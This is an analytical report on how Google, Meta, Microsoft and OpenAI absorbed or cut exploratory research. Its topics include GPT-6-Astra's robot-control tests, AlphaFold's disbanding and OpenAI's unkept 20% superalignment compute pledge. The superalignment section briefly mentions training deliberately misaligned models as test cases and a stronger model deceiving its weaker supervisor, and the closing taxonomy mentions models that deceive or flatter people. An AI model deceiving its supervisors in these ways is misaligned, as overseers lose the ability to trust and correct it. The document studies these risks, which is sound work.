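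The cylinder tests are close to what OpenAI's first robotics team did with Dactyl. Each test used only five starting positions, but the specialised systems did far better than Astra. Astra could usually hold the cylinder, but it could not reposition some fingers while the others kept their grip. The specialised systems had learned to do this through reinforcement learning, the method used for Dactyl. Six years after OpenAI closed that team, a general model still could not do what the team had worked on.

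Speed was another problem. In one Galbot test, Astra had to control a walking humanoid for 30 seconds. This took 250 calls to the model, averaging almost 40 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours. The simulation paused during each call, but a real robot cannot pause in the middle of a step.

Astra did much better with more help. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests on 12 sets of simulated tasks in which Astra could study recorded demonstrations beforehand, and it matched or beat the best published result on most of them. With up to ten times the usual number of steps, it completed 81.9% of the tasks in RoboDojo, a difficult set that often requires two arms, because it could notice its mistakes and try again. Extra time helped much less on eight real robot set-ups. A real robot can damage itself or drop something it cannot pick up again.

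*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of more than 2,000 trials. On real robots, Astra succeeded 40% of the time when given no demonstrations. It was reliable at simple picking and placing but failed some tasks completely. In a simulated test that required precise angles and combined movements, it succeeded 11.1% of the time.

Astra's cost and slowness also keep it out of most factories. 数智前线 reports that Astra took four hours and $55 to put pens in a holder. A single decision took 18.56 seconds, so it could make only about two in the 37 seconds it takes to load a part on one BMW production line. Astra is also too large to run on a robot, so a robot that lost its internet connection would have no controller unless it also carried a smaller model.

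Newer models have improved quickly. In a November test that gave language models control of a simulated humanoid, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, according to Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). It played every melody correctly on a toy piano. But the models still failed at basic housework, which was OpenAI's goal in 2016. Together they put only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

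Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general language models first and second among all robot controllers. The best of them finished one in ten of the hardest tasks with real robots, taking about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. Playground expects this success rate to reach nine in ten within a year if progress continues at its pace since September. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would reach about one in four. The higher forecast extrapolates from only three months of progress, and Playground sells robot evaluations, so the lower forecast deserves at least as much attention.

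This evidence supports OpenAI's claim that general models can control robots directly, but it does not show that specialised robot models are unnecessary. On ten RoboDojo tasks, Astra succeeded 26% of the time alone and 48% when it checked and corrected the movements proposed by π0.5, a leading specialised model. In those runs, π0.5 supplied about 86% of the movements. The Galbot Team had chosen mostly tasks that π0.5 was bad at, so the test if anything favoured Astra. Galbot makes robots and has a commercial interest in the result, but the other studies found similar weaknesses in precision and speed.

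Roboticists disagree about whether general models can take over robot control. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that one large model could well handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton thought Astra was too slow to react to sudden changes and would not "just take over everything". Russ Tedrake of MIT noted that companies working in factories collect site-specific data that general datasets cannot reproduce (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*).

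### Science, cost and the 2026 decision

The timing supports OpenAI's account. The company had long been losing billions of dollars, yet it was still recruiting roboticists in September. The main change over the next ten weeks was that people inside and outside the company saw what Astra could do with a robot. A company mainly trying to save money would probably have cut the hardware first, but OpenAI still plans to show a humanoid robot in 2027.

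OpenAI was also under financial pressure. Shao notes that it was trying to close a funding round ahead of its possible listing. An OpenAI engineer pointed to 15 open robotics jobs as evidence that the work was continuing. But 钟 (2026) observed in *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队* that OpenAI was advertising more than 800 jobs in total, so robotics made up less than 2% of its planned hiring.

For now, the second team's research is best described as absorbed. The robotics researchers work in the group that builds the general models, and those models show signs of robot training. Playground compared each language model's skill with robots to its skill at writing code, which usually rise together. GPT-6.2 Astra, released four days after the news about the robotics team, was much better with robots than its coding scores predicted. Playground suspects that labs now train their models specifically for this.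 OpenAI must have done most of that training before the reorganisation, so some of the robotics work may have moved into the general models before the researchers did.

Robot skill can also improve without such training. Anthropic tested its Opus 4.7 model on robotics tasks and wrote that the progress it saw did not come from a concerted effort to improve robotics. By July 2026 the company's researchers were also giving language models control of simulated and real robots, including a four-legged one (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026, *Claude plays robotics*). If OpenAI does train its models for robots, that work has been absorbed and is also partly unpublished, since outsiders have to infer it from test scores.

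OpenAI's portfolio may have narrowed even if it spends as much on robots as before. After closing the Sora app, it kept that team's world-simulation research going to support robotics, but by November it no longer considered that the best approach. The robotics researchers must now also compete for compute inside the main research group, where projects that improve the language model have an advantage. Work on precise finger control, which general models do worst, may have the most trouble getting compute.

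Other companies have not reached the same conclusion. Nvidia introduced a new version of GR00T, its dedicated robot model, the same week OpenAI's change became public, according to *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026). *Robotics & physical AI* (AIAIAI.FYI) cites a December Financial Times report that the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot were joining Google DeepMind in the race to build AI for humanoid robots. If Astra had clearly made separate robotics work unnecessary, other companies should be cutting back too. But Nvidia, which sells chips to robot makers, and Google can afford to pursue several approaches for longer than OpenAI can.

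## What happened to open-ended research inside Google, Meta and Microsoft?

In 2025 and 2026, Google broke up the team behind its Nobel Prize-winning protein research, Meta cut staff at FAIR and lost two of the lab's leaders, and Microsoft moved about 50 people from its research laboratory into a division that builds AI models. All three companies can pay for research out of large profits from advertising, software and cloud services, much as AT&T once paid for Bell Labs. This suggests that lack of money is not the main reason labs drop exploratory work.

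### The AlphaFold team

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its amino acid sequence. In 2020 its second version dominated CASP, a blind test in which programs predict structures that scientists have worked out in the laboratory but not yet released. Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

On 29 July 2026, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had disbanded its AlphaFold team. The newspaper had analysed job moves and talked to people familiar with them, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors had moved to other work over the previous year, and almost a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left Alphabet.

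Pushmeet Kohli, who founded and leads DeepMind's AI for Science team, told the newspaper that "our strategy over the last nine years has been to focus on grand challenges", with a concrete goal for every project. "The strategy has evolved," he added. The lab now also builds Gemini-powered systems to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026) calls the hardest of the old targets, including protein folding, "root node" bottlenecks.

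A team of protein specialists mostly produces better protein predictions, while a better Gemini-based assistant could help biologists, mathematicians and perhaps ordinary paying customers. Nelson's reasoning about companies with many products implies that Google would prefer the assistant even if both projects were equally good science.

Google still supports several lines of scientific research:

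- Enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, which some of the AlphaFold researchers joined.
- Drug discovery at Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that DeepMind spun out in 2021. It has partnerships with Novartis and Eli Lilly, and other AlphaFold researchers went there.
- General research assistants such as AI Co-Scientist and AlphaEvolve, which Google now offers together as Gemini for Science, according to a summary on daily.dev.

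AlphaFold's database of more than 200 million predicted structures and its prediction server also remain open to the public.

Scientists outside Google mostly found DeepMind's decision to break up the AlphaFold team reasonable. John Moult, a co-founder of the protein structure prediction contest CASP, said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, he says that DeepMind chose protein folding because it could tell clearly whether it had succeeded. "They did it," he says. "What's the next mission?" Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose group did some of the groundwork for AlphaFold, says she would have done exactly the same.

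Their judgement is more credible because neither works for Google, but it applies only to the problem that CASP measured in 2020. Many proteins change shape as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those changes or how other molecules will bind to them. DeepMind could have kept the team together for another decade to work on such questions, but it treated AlphaFold more like AlphaGo, as a project with a defined end.

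AlphaFold also earned Google little money directly. Scientific American reported that Hassabis's decision to give it away caused friction inside the company. More than three million researchers have used it. Independent groups built their own versions after DeepMind released the code and model weights of AlphaFold 3 for academic research. Moult expects the break-up to do little harm because these groups are continuing the work. Their work also means that Alphabet has less to gain from paying for the next version itself.

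The timing does not suggest that Google broke up the AlphaFold team mainly to catch up with its rivals. In early August 2026, DeepMind told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. Google's alarm about falling behind in coding came later. *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that DeepMind also said the moves reflected its changing scientific priorities. DeepMind told Engadget that many of the researchers still worked on science and technology across Google, DeepMind and Isomorphic (*Google DeepMind disbands its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold team*).

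Early in 2026 Jumper and another AlphaFold researcher, Jonas Adler, joined "Code Strike", a group Google had formed to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI coding. In June Jumper announced he was leaving for Anthropic, and Adler and a third AlphaFold colleague, Alexander Pritzel, followed. AlphaFold's success does not by itself explain why Jumper spent his last months at Google helping it compete in AI coding, because structural biology still had unsolved problems that he was unusually well qualified to study. He may have wanted to work on coding.

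### A new head for Google DeepMind

A week after the AlphaFold report, Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He still leads Isomorphic Labs. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, would take over and report to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu now oversees Gemini's development, the lab's frontier research and the Gemini app, so one manager weighs long-term research against the product.

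In his memo to staff, he sought the "clearest possible path to delivering on our ambitious Gemini roadmap", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Hassabis wrote that he wanted time for "the big picture", including the arrival of AGI and the use of AI to cure diseases. Pichai said the change would help Google move faster on its models while also shaping the future of AGI and science.

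The announcement partly confirmed what had already happened. Cai reported for Reuters in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* that Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year. Hassabis had handed most of the work of managing Gemini to his deputies soon after the project began in 2023.

Google was under pressure to catch up at the time. Gemini 3 had briefly led its rivals in November 2025, but new models from Anthropic and OpenAI soon overtook it, and Google's next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed its June release date. For *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) spoke to three DeepMind engineers who blamed the delay on a failure to prioritise coding. One of them said that Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. If so, protecting the business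 that made Google rich enough to support broad research distracted it from a new kind of product.

Two people told Cai that Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder with no executive title, had urged key staff to commit fully to Gemini. One of them said he also steered resources toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. That goal is very ambitious, but like OpenAI's automated researcher, it builds on the general-purpose model.

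Google disputed much of this account. A spokesperson told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, and that Hassabis's new role was an expansion. The company did not blame late models for the reshuffle. Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left the same day to start a company, and Google said his departure was unrelated, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

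Dean's departure may matter as much for exploratory research as Hassabis's new job. DeepMind had pursued a wider range of projects than its rivals. Dean and Oriol Vinyals, the original technical heads of Gemini, were among the departing leaders whose staff had unusual freedom to do research not directly linked to training Gemini. Google did not immediately share its plans for those teams or their projects, according to Cai.

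Google's supply of chips was also limited, although it designs its own. DeepMind and Google's cloud division had argued over how to divide the chips, and senior cloud managers expected Kavukcuoglu to ease the dispute. He had already been the cloud division's main contact at DeepMind. If he is more willing than Hassabis to give chips to paying customers, DeepMind will have fewer for its experiments.

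Google's leaders chose to concentrate on Gemini, although the company could afford a broader portfolio than its rivals. The experience of AT&T and Xerox suggested that exploratory work at a company like Google would be most at risk when its main business looked threatened, but in August 2026 Pichai was reporting strong results from Search, YouTube and cloud services. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google could do very well without the best model, whereas winning was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic.

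### How FAIR lost its standing at Meta

FAIR's decline took several years. Goldman (2025) interviewed seven former Meta employees about it for *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*. One, who left in 2021, remembered that researchers could suggest a project in robotics, computer vision or speech recognition to a manager "and just do it". By 2022 Meta had put FAIR inside Reality Labs, its division for virtual and augmented reality, and many researchers left.

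FAIR then did much to bring Meta back into the AI race. It developed Llama, a language model that Meta released in February 2023 for outsiders to use for free, and Llama 2, released that July. But many of Llama's creators left after a fight over compute with another Meta research team, whose rival model the company later abandoned. More than half of the first Llama paper's 14 authors had left within six months of its publication.

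Meta gave later versions of Llama to a new product organisation called GenAI. In January 2024 it put FAIR and GenAI into a single group, which a former FAIR leader described as a "blow". Once Llama had succeeded, Meta naturally wanted a product team to develop it, but this left FAIR without its most important project and its clearest justification for a share of Meta's chips.

Joelle Pineau, who led FAIR, announced in April 2025 that she would leave Meta. Days later Meta's GenAI team released Llama 4, which critics thought the company had rushed. Former employees told Goldman that FAIR was getting less compute than the generative AI teams, and Meta declined to discuss how it divided its chips. Pineau said that Meta still strongly supported exploratory research and that she was leaving for personal reasons.

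Yann LeCun, who founded FAIR and was temporarily running it again, called this "a new beginning". He said FAIR could return to the long-term goal of machines that understand the world, reason and plan, because GenAI was responsible for products. LeCun has long doubted that language models alone will reach human-level intelligence. He and the former employees could both be right, since FAIR could do more exploratory work even with a smaller share of Meta's compute.

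Some former researchers did not regret the change. Erik Meijer, whose team Meta laid off in 2022, thought a company interested in fundamental research should give the money to universities. Another former researcher expected Meta to return to exploration after a period of exploitation, the terms James March used in 1991.

Meta reorganised its AI work again that summer. It invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. In a memo that Fortune (2025) obtained, Mark Zuckerberg placed FAIR inside this division, along with the product teams and a new lab for the next generation of models. LeCun remained FAIR's chief scientist, but Meta appointed Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, as chief scientist of the whole division (Fortune, 2025).

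In August Wang split the division into four teams and led TBD Lab, the team developing large models, himself. The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang* describes FAIR's job as developing ideas that Meta could later use to train larger models. Exploratory research had a place in the new structure, but mainly as a source of ideas for the general-purpose model.

Meta cut about 600 AI jobs in October 2025 while TBD Lab kept hiring. Wang told staff that in a smaller organisation "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", according to *Meta is reportedly downsizing its legacy AI research team*. The cuts also affected product and infrastructure teams, so FAIR lost only some of the 600 jobs. But FAIR had about 1,000 employees that spring, so even a third of the cuts would have removed about a fifth of its staff.

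The next month the Financial Times reported that LeCun planned to leave and start a company. eWeek's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist to Exit and Launch Startup* linked his departure to Meta's shift from exploratory research toward selling AI tools quickly. LeCun also disagreed with the rest of the industry about the science, so he had reason to leave even if Meta had been willing to wait for products.

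FAIR still existed in June 2026, led by Rob Fergus. Meta was hiring the founders of Virtue AI, which makes AI security tools, at the time. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reports that one of them, Sanmi Koyejo, would work under Fergus. Another, Dawn Song, would report to Nat Friedman, whom Zuckerberg had put in charge of AI products and applied research.

Song became Meta's vice-president of AI research, the title Pineau had held while leading FAIR. *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026) reports that Song saw the next frontier as AI agents that are "economically valuable". Meta's most senior research title had therefore moved from the fundamental research lab to the part of the company closest to products.

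Zuckerberg has also described how products shape Meta's main models. In *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), he says that Meta trains them "end-to-end to be good personal agents". Wang's team worked especially hard on the models' understanding of images and video because people often need this when they use Meta's services. Zuckerberg also recalls approving spending of $100 billion or more before anyone had seen the models. Meta was evidently willing to risk that much on an uncertain result if the aim was a better general-purpose model for its own products.

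### Microsoft's AI Frontiers

Microsoft Research had traditionally let its staff choose their own problems. After ChatGPT's release, John Langford, a machine-learning researcher there, decided that this no longer worked well for AI. He thought one person with a clever idea was too slow and could not build a conventional model strong enough to show that the idea improved on it. In 2023 he and several colleagues set up a group to organise larger projects, as he recalls in *The End of AI Frontiers* (Langford, 2026).

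The group, AI Frontiers, had about 50 people. Much of its work was on agents, including AutoGen, a system for coordinating several agents, and Fara, a model that operates a computer. Langford and others in New York worked on more basic questions. They developed a new training objective, a better way to adjust a model's weights during training, and the Full Bandwidth Transformer, a variation on the standard language-model design that feeds a model's results back through it to improve its performance.

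AI Frontiers had itself narrowed the kind of research Microsoft did by replacing some individual projects with larger joint ones. Langford gives scientific reasons for this. If a convincing test of a new idea requires a team and a lot of compute, a lab can support fewer ideas even if it never has to sell anything. A shortage of compute often severely limited AI Frontiers too.

In early September 2026 Microsoft moved the group into Microsoft AI, a much larger division whose leaders came from the start-up Inflection AI. Langford writes that these leaders believed in "scaling, and aggressively not research". In practice this meant training larger models and putting most effort into collecting and improving data. He found his group's work unwelcome, placed his staff as well as he could and left. He reports that every other founding leader of AI Frontiers came to a similar conclusion.

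Langford accepts much of the business case for scaling. Larger models usually make better predictions, and a company can forecast the benefit of a larger model far more reliably than that of a research project. But he thinks Microsoft AI drew the wrong conclusion. He points to experiments at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which suggest that a variant of the Full Bandwidth Transformer might match a conventional model twice its size. If that held for the largest models, it could save a lot of money in an industry whose investments are approaching a trillion dollars.

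An example with invented numbers shows why a manager might still choose scale. Suppose a company can either spend another $1 billion to double the size of its model, or first spend $50 million testing a new design that has a 1 in 5 chance of giving the same improvement without the extra size. If the test fails, the company builds the larger model anyway.

| Choice | Average cost | Chance of paying more than $1 billion |
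|---|---|---|
| Build the larger model at once | $1 billion | 0% |
| Test the new design first | $50 million + 0.8 × $1 billion = $850 million | 80% |

Testing new designs first saves the company money on average, and would do so for any chance of success above 5%. But four times out of five, the company pays for both the test and the larger model, and finishes later. A manager who has to release a competitive model every few months may reasonably go straight to the larger model.

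If Langford is right, Microsoft gave up research on training methods, which a corporate laboratory would have economic reasons to keep. But his group had published its design, so Microsoft's rivals could use it too. Microsoft AI's leaders may also have objected on scientific grounds, doubting that results from small models would hold for large ones.

This account comes from one participant who lost the argument and left. The leaders he criticises might describe the merger and their view of research very differently. Langford himself gives some reasons for merging the groups. He knew of at least four separate efforts inside Microsoft to build the software for creating models, and he thought combining two AI organisations could reduce such duplication. Microsoft AI was also ahead of his group in some areas.

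Langford chose not to return to Microsoft Research, partly because he wanted a way to get his work into products. He had failed to get Microsoft AI to consider his ideas seriously even while working there, and expected to do worse from outside. He also felt that the research lab had broken an informal promise to let people who did good work continue it.

### Triggers, decisions and outcomes

| Group | What set off the change | Who made the decision | What happened to the work |
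|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold team | The main task was largely done, and DeepMind turned to Gemini-based tools for science | DeepMind's management | The dedicated team ended. Its members joined Gemini projects, other science teams and Isomorphic Labs, or left |
| FAIR | ChatGPT's success and Meta's attempts to catch up | Zuckerberg, and later Wang | Product teams absorbed Llama. Long-term research continued in a smaller lab |
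| AI Frontiers, by Langford's account | Microsoft combined two AI organisations | Microsoft management above the group | Microsoft AI absorbed the group, but its founding leaders left and the basic research lost support |

The scientific explanation is most convincing for AlphaFold, because independent experts agreed that the team had met its goal. Even there, a general-purpose model had not taken over protein prediction. Kohli argued for the new strategy based on what Gemini might do for many areas of science, and his argument did not depend on Gemini predicting proteins better than AlphaFold.

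At Meta and Microsoft, the researchers who lost out thought management was wrong about the science. LeCun expected human-level AI to need something other than today's language models, and Langford expected new designs to do better than simply making models larger. Management at both companies preferred the approach that promised a better product sooner, so its scientific judgement is hard to separate from its commercial interest, as in Jerry Tworek's dispute at OpenAI. The evidence of commercial pressure is stronger at Meta than at OpenAI, because Zuckerberg openly says he chooses the skills of Meta's models to suit its products.

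Google, Meta and Microsoft were all short of chips despite their profits. Researchers at Meta's FAIR fought another team for compute in 2023, Microsoft's AI Frontiers was often short of it, and Google had to divide its chips between DeepMind and cloud customers. A laboratory inside a rich company may not need to raise money from investors, but it still has to convince the company to give it chips.

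The three companies have also lost senior people who could have given exploratory research the protection Arora and colleagues thought it needed. Pineau, LeCun, Dean and Langford have left since spring 2025, and Hassabis no longer runs DeepMind day to day. He can still advise Kavukcuoglu on research, but a Google spokesperson told Cai that Kavukcuoglu has the final say on the lab's major decisions.

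## What became of OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute?

Senior managers can protect exploratory research only while they stay, so a lab might promise that research a fixed share of compute. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to superalignment, the control of AI systems much more capable than people. Less than a year later it disbanded the superalignment team, and people who knew the team's work told reporters that the team had never received anything close to a fifth.

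### What OpenAI promised

*Introducing Superalignment* (2023) named Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, as leaders of the new team. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system do what people intend. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on human ratings of its answers, and it expected this method to fail once models did work that people could not judge.

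The team had four years to solve the main technical problems. It planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to run it on the harder task of aligning superintelligence. The team would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and would automate the search for bad behaviour and its causes inside a model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI admitted that the plan might not succeed.

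OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Many readers took this to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute. The South China Morning Post reported that the mission would use a fifth of the company's computing power. Leike himself shortened the pledge when he wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

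OpenAI benefited from the pledge before it delivered any of the compute. Leike later told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". In their April 2026 investigation, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter issue *OpenAI #16*, they put the potential value of the promised compute at more than a billion dollars.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

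The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, came out in December 2023. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so the researchers used a small model to represent the people and a large one to represent the future system. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, and then trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. The large model usually did better than its teacher. With a teacher at the level of GPT-2 and a training method that reinforced its own confident answers, GPT-4 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to how OpenAI trained ChatGPT. The experiment also left open what would happen if the stronger model were trying to deceive its supervisor.

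The researchers used models OpenAI already had. Adjusting an existing model takes far less compute than training a new one, so a team with a small compute budget could do this kind of work.

### What the team received

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing six people familiar with the superalignment team, that the team's compute allocation never came close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set allocations every quarter. In between, researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The shortage kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

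One of the six said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year. It could also have meant 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it later told Farrow and Marantz that it received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute. One researcher added that most of this was on the company's oldest cluster, "with the worst chips". The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

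OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, and almost everyone who described the budget did so anonymously. Some of the same people may have spoken to both publications, so the two reports may not be fully independent. But both agree with what Leike wrote under his own name when he resigned. Murati's reported answer also makes it unlikely that the team had misunderstood how OpenAI was keeping the pledge, because she could have said so.

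### Why OpenAI refused the requests

Sutskever, a member of OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman in November 2023. After Altman returned, Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Kahn's sources said that nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments about compute. Five said the shortage grew worse after that November, while one insisted that the team had been short of compute from the start.

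If that one person is right, the board crisis cannot fully explain the shortfall, because OpenAI would already have been falling short while its chief scientist was leading the team and still had the standing to argue for it.

Sutskever formally left in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote in a series of posts that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and would reassign them within the company. Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research.

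Altman and Brockman answered Leike partly on scientific grounds. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, and argued that empirical understanding would help them decide how to proceed. Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on controlling future ones. A researcher could reasonably hold that view, since methods designed for systems that don't yet exist are hard to check. But OpenAI's leaders gave this reason after the team had collapsed, and it doesn't explain why they promised the compute ten months earlier.

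The scientific explanation for narrowing is also weak here because general-purpose models had not solved the team's problem, and OpenAI had said in 2023 that more capable models would make it harder. Commercial pressure is a better explanation, because ChatGPT was growing quickly and needed the same chips. But the only direct evidence that OpenAI moved the team's compute to products is that the researchers believed it did, and the board crisis gave Altman's allies a separate reason to be unhelpful to the team.

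### Testimony under oath

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had abandoned a charitable mission to enrich insiders. Three witnesses spoke about the superalignment team.

Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the company became less focused on research and more on products while she was there. OpenAI disbanded her team too, and she left because she saw no other job there where she could do the work she wanted. Under cross-examination she accepted that commercial products needed a great deal of compute, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", as the Piedmont Exedra reported.

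Sutskever told the court that the superalignment team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, gave the company's side, testifying that other teams were now doing some of the disbanded teams' research and that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety (Lopatto and Field, 2026).

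None of these accounts gives a figure for the team's compute. Ortutay and O'Brien report in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that the judge had warned lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Could anything but profit steer AI?* that the jury ruled for OpenAI on 18 May. The jury was not deciding whether OpenAI had kept the 20% pledge.

### How small a kept promise could be

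OpenAI pledged a share of the compute it had secured "to date", and a fast-growing lab soon has much more. Suppose it had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and used the same amount over the following year. If its use then tripled annually, it would use 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units over the four years, or 4,000 in total.

| Reading of the pledge | Compute owed over four years | Share of all compute used |
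|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 100 units, once | 20 units | 0.5% |
| A fifth of the 100 units, every year | 80 units | 2% |
| A fifth of everything OpenAI uses | 800 units | 20% |

On the first reading, compute is a quantity that researchers use up, like fuel. On the second, it is a set of machines, and the team could keep using a fifth of them for four years. OpenAI's wording allows either reading. Much of the public seems to have understood the pledge in the third way, which the words "to date" rule out.

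These percentages depend on the invented growth rate. If OpenAI's use doubled each year instead of tripling, the total would be 1,500 units, and the share under the first reading would be 1.3%. The base could also be larger than one year's use, because "secured" might include chips that Microsoft had agreed to supply later. If OpenAI had secured 400 units, including those later chips, a fifth would be 80 units, or 2% of the original total of 4,000.

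The team's share of compute also depends on how OpenAI spread the 20 units over the four years. If it spread them evenly, the team would get 5 units a year, which would be 5% of the company's compute in the first year but only 0.2% in the fourth. The reported 1% to 2% is well below the 5% for the first year, the only one in which the team existed. OpenAI could instead have provided one unit in each of the first three years and the other 17 in the fourth, when they would be just 0.6% of its annual use.

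OpenAI had a scientific reason to wait, since the team expected to need the most compute after it had built its automated researcher. The four years also do not end until July 2027, and OpenAI pledged the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, to which it expected "many teams" to contribute. So on the most generous reading, it could still keep its promise without the original team. But OpenAI never told the team of any plan to provide much more compute later, and such a plan would not by itself explain why it turned down small requests in the meantime.

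As a rough check, if a fifth of the secured compute was worth $1 billion, an even spread over four years would have given the team $250 million a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, so the team would have been due about 3.7% of that. The 1% to 2% it reportedly received would be worth $68 million to $136 million, between a quarter and just over half of the $250 million. The real value was probably lower, because the team had old chips and did some of its work in 2023, when OpenAI was smaller.

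Even $68 million would rent 1,000 modern chips for about four years, which is a lot for a team of roughly 25 people. The team was therefore probably well funded by university standards while still receiving much less than OpenAI had led it to expect.

### What a checkable pledge would need

Outsiders could not have checked OpenAI's pledge even with access to its quarterly budgets, because they would not have known what to compare them with. A pledge that they could check would need at least five things:

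- A base. The lab should say whether the percentage applies to the compute it has now or to all it will use, and whether chips it has ordered count.
- A period. An amount due each quarter would prevent the lab from putting off most of the compute until the last year.
- A named recipient. OpenAI pledged the compute to a problem and expected several teams to work on it, so it could have counted almost any related project.
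- A hardware standard. Suppose a lab has 80 new chips and 20 old ones, and each new chip does three times as much work. A team that gets all the old chips has 20% of the chips but only 7.7% of the computing power.
- An outside check. Someone independent should see the usage records and publish the result.

OpenAI could, for example, have promised the superalignment team up to 5% of its total computation in every quarter until mid-2027. In the example with tripling use, that would be 200 units, ten times what the first reading of the real pledge requires. The auditor would also need a record of refused requests, since a low figure could mean either that the team asked for little or that managers refused what it asked for.

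A firm guarantee has drawbacks. A lab that has promised compute for four years cannot easily follow Arrow's advice to drop approaches that turn out badly. It might also meet its target by relabelling product work as safety research. In 2023 OpenAI made a useful distinction by describing the new team's work as additional to its efforts to make ChatGPT safer, but it never said how it would classify a project that served both purposes.

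The people best placed to report a broken pledge had a financial reason to keep quiet. When Leike resigned, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed the company to take back vested shares from former employees who criticised it, and some of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their shares. Altman said that he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

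## Has exploratory safety research shrunk, or moved toward current products?

OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems that did not exist yet, and has since broken up or reorganised several other groups that worked on long-term dangers or AI's effects on society. But in 2026 it also slowed one model and shelved another because of safety concerns. A lab can do more safety work overall while doing less exploratory research.

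### Three kinds of safety work

Safety staff at a frontier lab do at least three different jobs:

- Release work: testing and safeguarding a model before the lab sells it. For example, staff check whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon, and add filters if it would.
- Alignment research on current models: running experiments to find out why existing models deceive or flatter people, and how to train them not to.
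- Exploratory safety research: studying AI systems that nobody has built yet, or what AI may do to jobs, politics and people's lives.

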